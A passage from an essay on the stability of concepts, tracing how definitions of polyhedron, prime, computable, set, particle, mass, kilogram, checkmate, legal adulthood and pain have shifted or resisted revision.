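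Astronomers could not settle by better measurement whether a planet may orbit something that itself orbits a star. No planet in the Solar System does, so for a long time they could call the Sun's large companions "planets" without deciding. Soter's and Margot's measures of dominance don't settle the question either, because a body can dominate its orbit around a brown dwarf just as well as around a star. Two astronomers could therefore agree that planets must dominate their orbits, and agree about Pluto, but disagree about whether the body at CD-35 2722 is a planet.

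## Are mathematical concepts themselves stable?

When Margot contrasted planets with triangles, he relied on a common view of mathematics. The definition of a triangle seems to settle every case in advance, so no new observation or court ruling is needed to decide what counts as one. If that is right, mathematical concepts should pass the stability test easily.

Proof also helps mathematicians to agree. *Rigour and proof* notes that a mathematician who thinks a proof is valid can generally convince others, or else come to see a flaw in it. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, one that only 1 and itself divide. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole published its factors:

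2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Anyone can check this by multiplying. Because the verdict on the number changed, someone could say that even "prime" fails the strict reading of the test. But Mersenne was mistaken only about one number, and on the weak reading the correction doesn't count against "prime", because everyone who does the multiplication makes the same correction.

Concepts also need to keep the same meaning throughout a proof. Suppose someone argues that every planet has cleared its orbit, that Pluto is a planet, and that Pluto has therefore cleared its orbit. The first premise is true on the IAU's list of planets and the second on the old list, but the conclusion is false on both. *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice* (2011) calls definite, fixed concepts "Fregean", after the logician Gottlob Frege, and concepts that are open to modification "Lakatosian",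 after the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A concept could fit both descriptions if mathematicians hold it fixed within each proof but change it over a century.

Even "triangle" needs a qualification. On a globe, the equator and two lines of longitude can enclose a figure whose three right angles add up to 270 degrees. Mathematicians call this a spherical triangle, although Euclid proved that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. In *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, Shapiro (2025) mentions surfaces whose curvature varies from place to place, where it is unclear what counts as a straight side. He thinks "Euclidean triangle" is a better candidate for a concept that no new case can unsettle.

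### Cubes with holes

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retells the history of a formula as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in the footnotes. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811, and the teacher in the dialogue presents a version of it in which the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber:

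- Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
- Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
- Remove the triangles one by one, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still stays the same.
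- The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many mathematicians thought this settled the matter, but in 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier pointed out that a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it breaks the formula. He had seen crystals in a friend's collection that enclosed other crystals. The hollow cube has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. The proof fails at the first step, because nobody can stretch two separate surfaces into one flat sheet.

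Whether the hollow cube refutes Euler's formula depends on whether it is a polyhedron. In 1794 Legendre had defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by flat faces, which includes the hollow cube. Ernest de Jonquières objected in 1890 that it was really two polyhedra, because a point could not travel over the whole surface without leaving it. This makes a polyhedron a kind of surface rather than a solid. But two triangular pyramids joined along an edge have a connected surface, and their vertices minus edges plus faces come to 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, instead of Euler's 2. August Möbius's definition excluded them by requiring exactly two faces to meet at each edge. A picture frame with mitred corners meets that requirement and gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so de Jonquières added a condition about cross-sections to exclude it.

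The small stellated dodecahedron, a spiky solid that Kepler described in 1619, caused a different problem. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. With 12 corners and 30 edges, it gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. But if someone counts the 60 triangles visible on the outside as its faces instead, it has 32 corners and 90 edges, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Whether the formula holds for this solid therefore depends on what counts as a face.

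Ludwig Schläfli refused to call this solid a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. That protects the formula, but if a polyhedron is by definition something that satisfies it, there is nothing left to prove. Other mathematicians restricted the theorem, for example to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Others looked for a more general formula. For a surface with n tunnels through it, and no ring-shaped faces,

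V − E + F = 2 − 2n,

which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the picture frame.

Shapiro thinks that, before anyone asked, nothing settled whether a picture frame was a polyhedron. Ancient geometers proved theorems about cubes and pyramids without a rule that decided every case, so "polyhedron" had open texture. A pupil in Lakatos's dialogue argues instead that the early geometers' concept did not include hollow cubes or picture frames. On this view, Legendre's definition was broader than he intended, and the people who kept inventing new definitions were preserving the old concept while their opponents stretched it.

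The pupil may be right about what Legendre had in mind, but it is hard to tell a concept that excludes hollow cubes from one that nobody has applied to them. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the pupil's history is too neat, since Kepler's star solids were older than Euler's formula. Either way, mathematicians who agreed on every count of corners, edges and faces disagreed for decades about what the formula applied to.

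*Polyhedra and the abominations of Leviticus* compares their dispute with the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of how people treat things that fit none of their categories, such as certain animals. It proposes that social processes affect the style and content of mathematical knowledge. If so, a differently organised community might have settled on another definition of a polyhedron, though it would still have found that 16 − 32 + 16 is 0.

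### Is 1 a prime number?

The concept of a prime number changed with less struggle. If a prime is a number that only 1 and itself divide, 1 seems to qualify. Christian Goldbach counted it as prime in the 1740s, but Euler did not. D. N. Lehmer still included it in his 1914 table of primes up to ten million. Mathematicians now usually require a prime to have exactly two divisors, which excludes 1 but doesn't change which larger numbers are prime.

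Mathematicians stopped counting 1 as a prime because this made theorems easier to state, not because they had discovered anything new about 1. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. For example, 6 is 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 6 would also be 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and so on. Mathematicians could have kept 1 as a prime and written "primes other than 1" in this theorem and many others. The decision resembles the one about Pluto, but it has caused much less trouble, probably because the people on both sides wanted to use primes for the same things.

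A deeper change came from applying the concept to new kinds of number. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed that factorisation is unique in certain extended number systems. Ernst Kummer had already found that it can fail there. A simpler example uses numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers (whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones). In this system,

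6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

To check that these are different factorisations, and not two stages of breaking 6 down, give each number the size

N(a + b√−5) = a² + 5b².

The size of a product is the product of the sizes. Since 2 has size 4, it could only split into two factors of size 2, leaving aside the trivial factors 1 and −1. Similarly, 3 has size 9 and would need two factors of size 3, while 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 have size 6 and would each need one factor of size 2 and one of size 3. But a² + 5b² can never equal 2 or 3, so none of the four factors breaks down any further.

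So 2 is still prime in this system by the familiar definition. But Euclid had proved that among the ordinary whole numbers, a prime that divides a product also divides at least one of the factors. In the new system, 2 lacks this property. It divides 6, which is the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, but it divides neither factor, because half of either one is not in the system. As with "mother", two features that had always occurred together no longer did.

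Mathematicians called numbers with Euclid's property "prime", meaning that whenever such a number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. They called numbers that cannot be broken down "irreducible". So the definition of "prime" that children learn at school is now the definition of "irreducible" in algebra. In some number systems, 2 is irreducible but not prime.

This did not change anyone's verdict on 2 as an ordinary whole number, since the two properties coincide for whole numbers. But the question "Is 2 prime?" is now incomplete unless the context makes clear which number system it concerns. In algebra textbooks, −3 also counts as prime among the integers, though a schoolteacher would probably leave it off a list of primes. Zayton (2022), in *Open texture, rigor, and proof*, reports that Shapiro and Roberts give "prime natural number" as an example of a concept without open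 texture. The word "natural" limits the concept to ordinary counting numbers, which excludes all of these awkward cases.

### What counts as computing?

In the 1930s logicians wanted to show that no mechanical method could answer certain mathematical questions. People had used mechanical methods such as long division for centuries, but to prove that none exists for a task, logicians first had to define the concept exactly. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which one calculates by substituting expressions into others. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined recursive functions by equations from which one can derive each value. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape.

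These definitions pick out exactly the same functions on the whole numbers, although they look very different. Stephen Kleene proved that the functions definable in the lambda calculus are the recursive ones, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions. Such proofs basically work by showing that each system can imitate another. For example, we can code everything about a machine at one moment, including its tape, as a single number, and a recursive function can then turn that number into the next moment's number. Conversely, a machine can work through the consequences of a set of equations until it reaches the value it needs.

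The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions a person could compute by following rules, given unlimited time and paper. The equivalence proofs don't establish the thesis, because all of the definitions could have missed the same thing. But they are good evidence for it, because people who started from different ideas of a mechanical method arrived at the same boundary. That hasn't happened with the boundary of "jade".

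In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel described a way to do better, now known as a squeezing argument. Let I be the things to which an informal concept applies. Find an exact condition A that is enough for the concept to apply, and an exact condition B that anything must meet for it to apply:

A ⊆ I ⊆ B,

where the symbol ⊆ means that whatever meets the condition on the left also meets the one on the right. If someone can then prove that B ⊆ A, all three must coincide, although nobody has defined I.

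Kreisel's own example was the concept of a valid argument in elementary logic. If accepted rules lead step by step from the premises to the conclusion, the argument is valid. If an argument is valid, no mathematical structure makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Gödel had proved in 1929 that whenever no such structure exists, the rules do lead from the premises to the conclusion. The two exact conditions therefore cover the same arguments, and so does the informal concept of validity, which lies between them.

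For computability, A can be the functions that a Turing machine computes, which are all computable because a patient person could follow the machine's table. B can be the functions that Turing's human clerk could compute. This clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many states of mind, and sees and changes only a limited part of the paper at each step. Turing showed how a machine could imitate any such clerk, so the squeeze succeeds if such a clerk could compute every computable function.

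The argument's weak points are its two links to the informal concept, which no theorem can establish. Someone who takes "computable" to mean computable in practice will reject A ⊆ I. Shapiro gives the example of an Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing its value at (5, 5) would take more particles than the universe contains. A Turing machine can compute it in principle, but some of the thesis's early critics denied that functions like this are computable. Someone who counts any physical device as a computer could reject I ⊆ B, because an unknown physical process might do something no clerk can. The argument works if "computable" means what a rule-following person could compute with unlimited resources, but settling on that meaning already involves some choices. Boker and Dershowitz's *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* aims to organize the many interpretations of the thesis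 and the attempts to prove or disprove it.

Even with unlimited resources, it remained open what an algorithm must do to compute a function that has no value for some inputs. On the standard definition, it must give the right value whenever there is one and give no output otherwise, usually because it runs forever. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley disagree and think the algorithm must also indicate when there is no value. Suppose f(n) is 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops, and has no value if it doesn't. On the standard definition, f is computable, because we can run the program and write 1 if it stops. On Oliver and Smiley's definition, f is not computable, because an algorithm for f would determine whether any given program stops, and Turing's work shows that no algorithm can do this.

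The two definitions agree about every function that has a value for all inputs. Shapiro thinks that nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s favoured either definition for functions that lack a value for some inputs, but that the standard one has since proved fruitful. So the convergence on a single class of functions was real, but it did not cover every case that mathematicians later cared about.

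### How much can a definition settle?

Shapiro concludes that, at least historically, open texture has been more the rule than the exception in mathematics. He accepts that rigorous definitions now seem to have removed it from "polyhedron" and "computable". Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, link mathematicians' resistance to open texture with the importance of rigorous proof. If new kinds of polyhedron could turn up at any time, mathematicians would have to keep rechecking old results before relying on them.

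Zayton thinks that mathematicians could cope with this. A good proof is detailed enough to show which step fails for a counterexample. Cauchy's proof fails for the hollow cube at the step that flattens the surface, so one remedy is to restrict the theorem to surfaces that can be flattened. Zayton adds that human error already threatened the certainty of proofs, and that the same features of good proofs help with both problems.

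Vecht holds that only algebraic definitions escape open texture. The definition of a group is an example. A group is a collection with an operation that combines any two members into a third and meets three conditions. Grouping does not matter, as in (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), one member leaves the others unchanged, and every member has an inverse that cancels it. The integers form a group under addition but not under multiplication, because no integer multiplied by 2 gives 1. The definition doesn't depend on what the members are, so it seems that no surprising new object could upset it.

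Zayton objects that this assumes we can settle once and for all what could satisfy the axioms. Mathematicians usually understand the collections in question as sets, so if "set" has open texture, "group" inherits some of it. Vecht also thinks his conclusion has unfortunate consequences for attempts to give mathematics a foundation.

Tanswell (2017), in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, argues that even mathematical concepts are not safe from instability, partly because mathematicians may not work with the concepts they profess to use. Officially they may define everything in terms of sets, but set theory plays almost no role in some areas of topology, even in published proofs. Zayton finds this convincing as a description of practice, but it leaves open whether mathematicians could close their concepts if they chose to.

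Closing a concept with formal axioms can also leave out part of what people meant by it. The standard axioms for the natural numbers include induction: if 0 has a property, and every number with the property passes it on to the next number, then all of them have it. Mathematicians apply this to any property. A formal version in the usual kind of logic covers only properties expressible in the theory's own symbols. Its axioms also fit structures that contain all the ordinary numbers followed by extra ones that nobody could reach by counting up from 0. Most people would say the extra ones are not natural numbers. A stronger logic can exclude them, but philosophers disagree about whether we can understand that logic without already relying on ideas such as "every possible collection". In this case the informal concept seems, if anything, more definite than the formal one.

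### How many real numbers are there?

The concept of a set matters more than most because mathematicians can use it to define nearly everything else in mathematics. An early conflict in its history was about size. Galileo noticed that each whole number 1, 2, 3, … has its own square 1, 4, 9, …, so the numbers and the squares pair off exactly, which suggests that there are as many squares as numbers. But the squares are only some of the numbers, and Euclid had stated that the whole is greater than the part, so there should be fewer squares. These two ways of comparing size never conflict for finite collections.

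Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle for infinite collections and gave up Euclid's principle, and mathematicians now follow him. Shapiro cites work by Paolo Mancosu showing that a consistent but less elegant theory can keep Euclid's principle instead, so logic alone did not require Cantor's choice.

A similar question arises about which collections are sets. Shapiro imagines collecting his favourite things, among them his old running shoes and the number 17. He grows fond of the collection and adds it to itself. On the standard account, one forms a set from things that are already available, so no set can contain itself. Gödel and the philosopher George Boolos thought that mathematicians had always had this one definite idea. Shapiro tentatively suggests that the older idea of a collection was open, and that the standard theory sharpens it in one of several possible ways. Alternative theories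 in which a set can contain itself are consistent if the standard theory is.

But even accepting the standard axioms, known as ZFC, does not settle every question. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (numbers that can be written as infinite decimals, such as π) than whole numbers. Given any endless list of decimals, we can write one that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, avoiding 0s and 9s so that it isn't a listed number written another way. The new number is nowhere on the list, so no list pairs all the real numbers with the whole numbers. Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. If the ZFC axioms are consistent, they cannot disprove this hypothesis, as Gödel showed in 1938, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.

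In ZFC, there is a set of the smallest size larger than that of the whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is true if this set is the same size as the set of real numbers, and false if it is smaller. Everyone involved accepts Cantor's definition of "same size", and both sets are described exactly, but the definition and the axioms together do not settle whether they are the same size.

Zayton describes a continuing debate between people such as John Steel, who think there is one determinate universe of sets, and people such as Joel David Hamkins, who think there are many. If there is one, the continuum hypothesis is presumably true or false, and we might learn which from new axioms. If there are many, it can be true in some and false in others, and looking for the single right answer is a mistake.

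The two sides already share the relevant theorems, so their dispute is more like the one about Pluto than the one about Mersenne's number. A new axiom could settle the hypothesis for everyone who adopted it, but someone who believes in many universes could reply that the axiom describes only some of them. Everyone might eventually accept a sufficiently useful axiom, as they did Cantor's pairing principle, so "set" has not clearly failed the weak reading. But there is no agreed account of what knowledge would bring the two sides together.

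Geometers resolved a similar problem in the nineteenth century by accepting Euclid's geometry and its rivals as theories of different kinds of space. Shapiro thinks mathematicians could treat theories of sets the same way if they regarded them as ordinary mathematical theories. But the philosopher Penelope Maddy wants set theory to be "a court of final appeal" for questions of existence and proof, which requires mathematicians to settle on one official theory. Tanswell would use conceptual engineering, the assessment and repair of concepts, to make progress in the debate.

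### The old word and the new definition

Once mathematicians have fixed a definition and the background theory it relies on, the resulting concept is about as stable as a concept can be. "Convex polyhedron" and "prime natural number" easily pass the weak reading, even if nobody has determined whether some very large number is prime. But "g-mother" passed it too, and the test also requires that the concept be the one people had before.

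That condition is hard to apply to words with a long history. Waismann thought the question of whether a word has kept its meaning is often too blurred to have an answer, and Shapiro says the same of "computable" before and after the 1930s. For "polyhedron", a definition that includes picture frames and one that excludes them can classify every solid in Euclid the same way, so either can fairly be said to continue the old concept. Two mathematicians who adopt different definitions can both be consistent and still give different answers to the question that divided Lhuilier and de Jonquières.

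"Triangle" is more stable than "polyhedron" because, for figures on a flat surface, the definition rarely conflicts with an idea people already have. A child who mistakes a thin triangle for a stick can correct the mistake by counting its sides. But counting faces would not have persuaded de Jonquières that a picture frame was a polyhedron, since he and Lhuilier agreed on how many it had.

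## Does any concept outside mathematics pass the test?

The names of the chemical elements have come closest to passing so far, and "planet" did much worse. "Electron" looks like an even better candidate than "gold". Atoms of lead differ in weight, but physicists have never found two electrons with different masses or charges. There are no near-electrons either, since even the muon, which has the same charge, is about 207 times as heavy. In 1932 Carl Anderson found a particle with an electron's mass and the opposite charge, which some physicists called a positive electron. The name "positron" soon prevailed, and the discovery raised no doubt about which of the already known particles were electrons.

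### Counting electrons

Physicists agree much less about what an electron is. According to *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics* (2026), classical physics, quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and solid-state physics each have a different concept of a particle. In some semiconductors, for instance, physicists treat an electron as having less than a tenth of its usual mass, because the crystal around it changes how it responds to a force. *Quantum Mechanics* (2026) holds that quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with relativity, has settled that a particle is a spread-out excitation of a field, not a point. But *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) finds still no agreement on what quantum field theories are about, and argues that their models describe neither fields nor particles.

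This disagreement could be as harmless as the one about whether penguins are heavy. Physicists with different views about the nature of electrons can still agree about which tracks in a detector came from electrons.

It is less harmless that physicists can disagree about whether any particles are present. Someone who accelerates through empty space should detect particles where someone moving at a constant velocity detects none. Physicists worked this out in the 1970s and call it the Unruh effect. Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas (2007), in *The Unruh effect and its applications*, credit it with a crucial role in the understanding that the particle content of a field theory depends on the observer. The accelerating observer should find a bath of particles with the temperature

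T = ħa / (2πck),

where a is the acceleration and ħ, c and k are constants of nature. To reach even one degree above absolute zero, the observer would have to accelerate about 25 billion billion times as fast as a falling stone.

*There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012) imagines two observers in the same region. Mort moves at a constant velocity and finds a vacuum, while Velma accelerates and her detector clicks. The paper concludes that fields are basic, since both observers encounter the same field. *The relational ontology of contemporary physics* (2022) concludes that particles can exist relative to one detector and not another, and adds that in curved spacetime there is generally no unique number of particles. *Path integral and particle ontology* (2022) defends particles, because physicists can calculate what both observers detect by summing over possible particle paths.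 *Are Rindler Quanta Real?* describes another possible answer, that everyone should say no actual particles are there, because Mort's vacuum contains exactly zero of his particles but no definite number of Velma's.

Mort and Velma can both learn the whole theory and agree about when each detector will click, but still disagree about whether the clicks show that particles are present. So "particle" may well fail even the weak reading of the test.

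"Electron" does better. *Global ontologies for relativistic quantum systems and quantum field theory* (2018) shows that the effect extends to fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. But *Massive Unruh particles cannot be directly observed* (2017) reaches the conclusion in its title using two different ways of counting particles in a limited region. Electrons have mass, so nobody could directly detect the disputed ones. "Electron" still fails the strict reading, because physicists once took it for granted that the number of electrons in a box was the same for everyone. It passes the weak reading for every experiment that anyone is likely to do.

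### Newton's two masses

Newton's followers believed two things about mass. A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no quantity does both. A body's proper mass m is the same for everyone, but its momentum at speed v is not mv. Its relativistic mass,

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

gives the right momentum when multiplied by v, but it depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. At 60% of the speed of light, M is 1.25 times m. At the 30 km/s at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, which was far too little for Newton's early followers to notice.

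In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to proper mass or relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he answered that it partially referred to both but did not determinately refer to either. A Newtonian who said that the Earth has more mass than the Moon was right on either interpretation. One who said that a body keeps the same mass when it speeds up was right about proper mass and wrong about relativistic mass, and on Field's view there is no fact about which the Newtonian meant. In this respect "mass" is like "mother" before egg donation, since two criteria had always picked out the same thing as far as anyone could tell.

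Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, thinks such words are more stable than philosophers have claimed. Thomas Kuhn had argued that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's "mass" refer to different things, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. Norton replies that both theories give the Moon almost exactly the same mass. In his terms, the possible meanings of the word are sparse, so a theory can be somewhat wrong about mass and still be about mass, as long as no other nearby meaning fits better.

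This is a good reply to Kuhn but a weaker one to Field, because relativity itself supplies two candidates, relativistic mass and proper mass, with similar but distinct values. Measured from the Sun, the Moon's relativistic mass exceeds its proper mass by roughly 360 trillion kilograms, a tiny fraction of the Moon's total mass.

When a term's reference is indeterminate in this way, Papineau (1996) recommends tightening its definition. Physicists have largely done so with "mass". Brown (2007) reports in *On the concept of mass in relativity* that relativistic mass had been in decline for about fifteen years and that its opponents called proper mass "mass". By his account, the debate was about which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners. That sounds like a choice rather than a discovery, like the decision to stop counting 1 as a prime. "Mass" fails the strict reading but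 nearly passes the weak one, though it may no longer be quite Newton's concept.

Precise definitions did not prevent any of this. Hampton uses the definition of momentum, mass times velocity, to show how exact science can be, but that definition is exact only for people who have already settled which kind of mass they mean.

### A kilogram of metal

Perhaps people can avoid such trouble by choosing a standard and agreeing to follow it. The gram was originally the mass of a cubic centimetre of water at 4°C. Later, until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a particular platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype. As NIST's *Kilogram* explains, the cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, even if it gained or lost metal or dirt.

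The kilogram used to be defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder. Over a century, the cylinder's official copies gained about 50 micrograms on average relative to it. By that definition, the copies had become heavier. But NIST, the American standards institute, says the cylinder may have been losing mass, and thinks it most likely that both happened. Scientists could suspect this only because they also thought of the kilogram as a fixed amount of mass, which the cylinder could fail to preserve.

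The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant h, which appears in the laws of quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, describes how laboratories get from this number to a mass. In a Kibble balance, a current I in a coil of wire produces a magnetic force that holds up a mass m against gravity g:

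mg = IBl,

where B is the strength of the magnetic field and l is the length of the wire. B and l are hard to measure accurately. So the laboratory also moves the coil through the same field at speed v, which produces a voltage U = vBl. Combining the two equations removes both of them:

m = IU / (gv).

Quantum effects relate the current and voltage to the Planck constant, h. Other laboratories count the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere by dividing its volume by the volume each atom occupies in the crystal. They then multiply that count by the mass of one atom to get the sphere's mass.

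Scientists chose the value of the Planck constant, h, so that the prototype's mass would still be one kilogram when the definition changed, to within about 10 micrograms. Even so, "the prototype has a mass of exactly one kilogram" was no longer true by definition and became a testable claim. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2026) gives an adjusted figure for the prototype's mass that is 12 micrograms below a kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so the old claim could still be true.

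Laboratories do not yet agree with one another closely enough to use the definition independently, so they share a consensus value. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) averages the last three comparisons, which put the prototype at 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms below a kilogram:

(18.8 + 15.2 + 10.7) / 3 = 14.9.

The previous value was 7 micrograms below, so adopting the average would have changed it by 8. The committee's rules allowed it to limit any change to 5, and it settled on 12 below. It accepted a figure that differed from its own average to keep measurements steady from one comparison to the next.

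"Kilogram" fails the strict reading because the verdict on the prototype changed. It passes the weak reading as long as people defer to the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which adopts the definitions. The remaining differences between laboratories are in their measurements, and better instruments should reduce them.

The conference can also amend other standards. Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026) reports that it voted in October to make that change. 罗 (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, explains that since 1972 timekeepers had added 27 leap seconds to keep clocks within about 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation. The new rule lets the difference grow to an hour. The conference acted partly because changes in the Earth's rotation meant that clocks might soon have to skip a second instead of adding one, which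 had never happened before. The second itself may also be redefined, and *Special Session* gives 2030 as the target.

### Checkmate and coming of age

Chess players agree more about checkmate than scientists do about mass. A player is in checkmate when the opponent is attacking their king and no legal move ends the attack. The board has 64 squares and the pieces move in fixed ways, so anyone with enough patience can work out whether a position is checkmate.

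The position alone doesn't always show whether a player is in checkmate. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn can capture it on the next move only, as if it had advanced one square. Suppose a two-square advance attacks the king and this capture is the only way to stop the attack. The player is not in checkmate, but someone who didn't know the last move could think so. Italian players did not adopt this capture until about 1880, so in 1870 the same moves could have ended a game in Rome but not in London.

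The age of legal adulthood has changed more recently, falling from 21 to 18 in England and Wales in 1970 and from 20 to 18 in Japan in April 2022. Lawmakers also have to say when a person reaches a given age. English judges held that this happened at the start of the day before the birthday, until Parliament moved it to the birthday itself. Someone born on 29 February becomes an adult on 1 March in England but on 28 February in Taiwan.

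Whether such changes count against a concept depends on how the concept is defined. If "legal adult" meant "person of at least 20" in Japan, lawmakers replaced the concept in 2022. But it more plausibly means "person whom the law in force treats as an adult". In that case, millions of Japanese people aged 18 and 19 became adults that April, much as they otherwise would have on a birthday, and earlier judgments that they were not adults remained correct. With the country and date specified, "legal adult" comes close to passing even the strict reading of the test, and "checkmate" passes it under any fixed set of rules.

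Fertility medicine creates many problems for "mother" but very few here. If doctors create two embryos on the same day and freeze one for twenty years, the resulting siblings come of age twenty years apart, because lawmakers count age from birth. This case is easy partly because the rule depends on a date. A rule that uses an everyday concept can be no clearer than that concept. Hampton mentions a harder case from the Covid-19 pandemic, when British politicians argued about whether gatherings during lockdown were parties or work events.

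Concepts created by rules, such as checkmate, pass the test less trivially than "g-mother" did. Nobody had a concept of checkmate before the game had rules, so applying the rules does not replace an older concept. Legal adulthood is in between, because the law defines it but an older concept of being grown up remains. People who know what the statute says can still ask whether a 17-year-old is really grown up.

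### And, identical, longer than

Logicians define "and" exactly, so that "A and B" is true when A and B are both true, and is otherwise false. Their rule for "or" is equally simple, but Hampton's findings suggest that people do not always follow such rules. Only 10% of people thought that a mushroom was a vegetable, and nobody thought that it was a fruit. If they had all followed the logicians' rule, at most 10% would have accepted that it was a fruit or a vegetable, but 50% did. They may have treated "fruit or vegetable" as the name of a broad category of food. Most of them would probably have accepted a correction, so the result counts against the strict reading more than the weak one.

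There are also cases that the rule for "and" does not cover. If people are undecided about whether a man of 180 cm is tall, they are also undecided about whether he is not tall, and the rule does not settle whether "he is tall and he is not tall" is false. Some logicians extend the rule so that a sentence with two undecided parts is itself undecided. Supervaluationists conclude that the sentence is false because it is false on every acceptable way of drawing the line between tall and not tall. Both approaches agree with the original rule whenever the parts are clearly true or false. "And" therefore passes the test easily for clear statements but may not pass for vague ones.

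The rule for "identical" is even shorter: everything is identical to itself and to nothing else. The difficulty is knowing what counts as a thing. If someone puts two coins into two boxes, there are four possible arrangements, because each coin can go into either box. If two electrons have the same spin and each box has room for only one such electron, physicists count only one arrangement, because swapping the electrons doesn't produce another.

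*Understanding Quantum Theory* (2026) suggests that a system of particles such as electrons contains them only potentially, as an undivided object might contain parts that become actual when it is divided. *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) quotes a participant in the debate who disagrees with several philosophers and denies that identity is essential to the concept of an entity. No one has proposed that a thing could fail to be itself. Both sides know the same physics but disagree about whether electrons are the sort of thing to which "identical" applies.

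"Longer than" had to change more. Suppose that two rods are each one metre long at rest and pass each other lengthwise at 60% of the speed of light. An observer travelling with either rod measures the other as

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 metres.

Each observer finds that their own rod is longer, and neither is mistaken. Measuring a moving rod requires marking both ends at the same time, and the two observers disagree about which events are simultaneous. Friedman's *Simultaneity in Newtonian Mechanics and Special Relativity* describes the view that relativity changed the meaning of "simultaneous" so much that comparing the old and new theories becomes problematic. But everyone who learns the theory makes the same adjustment and asks, "Longer for which observer?", which is the pattern the weak reading allows.

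These concepts are probably not outside mathematics. Mathematicians use "and" and "identical" in every proof. "Longer than" is partly mathematical, because for any one observer, if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. The part that changed was the physics of how this ordering applies to rods.

### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

Pain seems far from mathematics, yet people rarely disagree about whether a stubbed toe hurts, and the person who stubbed it can hardly be wrong. The test is awkward to apply here because it compares people with the same knowledge, and nobody else can feel that person's pain. Everyone can still share the person's reports and brain scan results.

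In 1928 the psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a condition now known as pain asymbolia. People who have it, usually after brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts, but they don't pull away and may even smile. Some patients who received morphine or a lobotomy for chronic pain have also said that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them.

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as, among other things, an unpleasant experience. If the experience is not unpleasant for these patients, it is not pain by this definition, even if they call it pain. The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that people with asymbolia feel pain without being in pain. Colin Klein has argued that they are in pain but have lost the usual concern for their bodies.

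For most people the sensation and the distress come together, so they have never needed to decide which one makes an experience pain. The patients know better than anyone how the pinprick feels, but not whether the word "pain" requires that it bother them, so they can't decide the question for everyone else. A scan that showed activity in the regions linked to sensation and none in those linked to distress wouldn't settle it, since all sides could accept the scan and still disagree. Pain could still be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a bedrock concept, one that people cannot explain in more basic terms, but "pain" probably fails the weak reading in these cases.

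### Does stability require mathematics?

Hampton proposes three sources of validation for concepts: the world, the language community and the individual's own experience. Physicists look to the world to find out what an electron is. Chess players and lawyers look to rules that a community has adopted. A person may notice a quality in the taste of certain wines and have a private category for it, which others can learn if it gets a name.

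His scheme helps explain why some of these concepts are more stable than others. People agree most when they all accept the same source. The rules of chess alone determine what counts as "checkmate". With pain, the patient's experience conflicts with the definition doctors have adopted. Hampton notes that a word can have both an exact legal or scientific sense and a looser everyday one, and people using different senses can disagree even though each sense is fairly stable.

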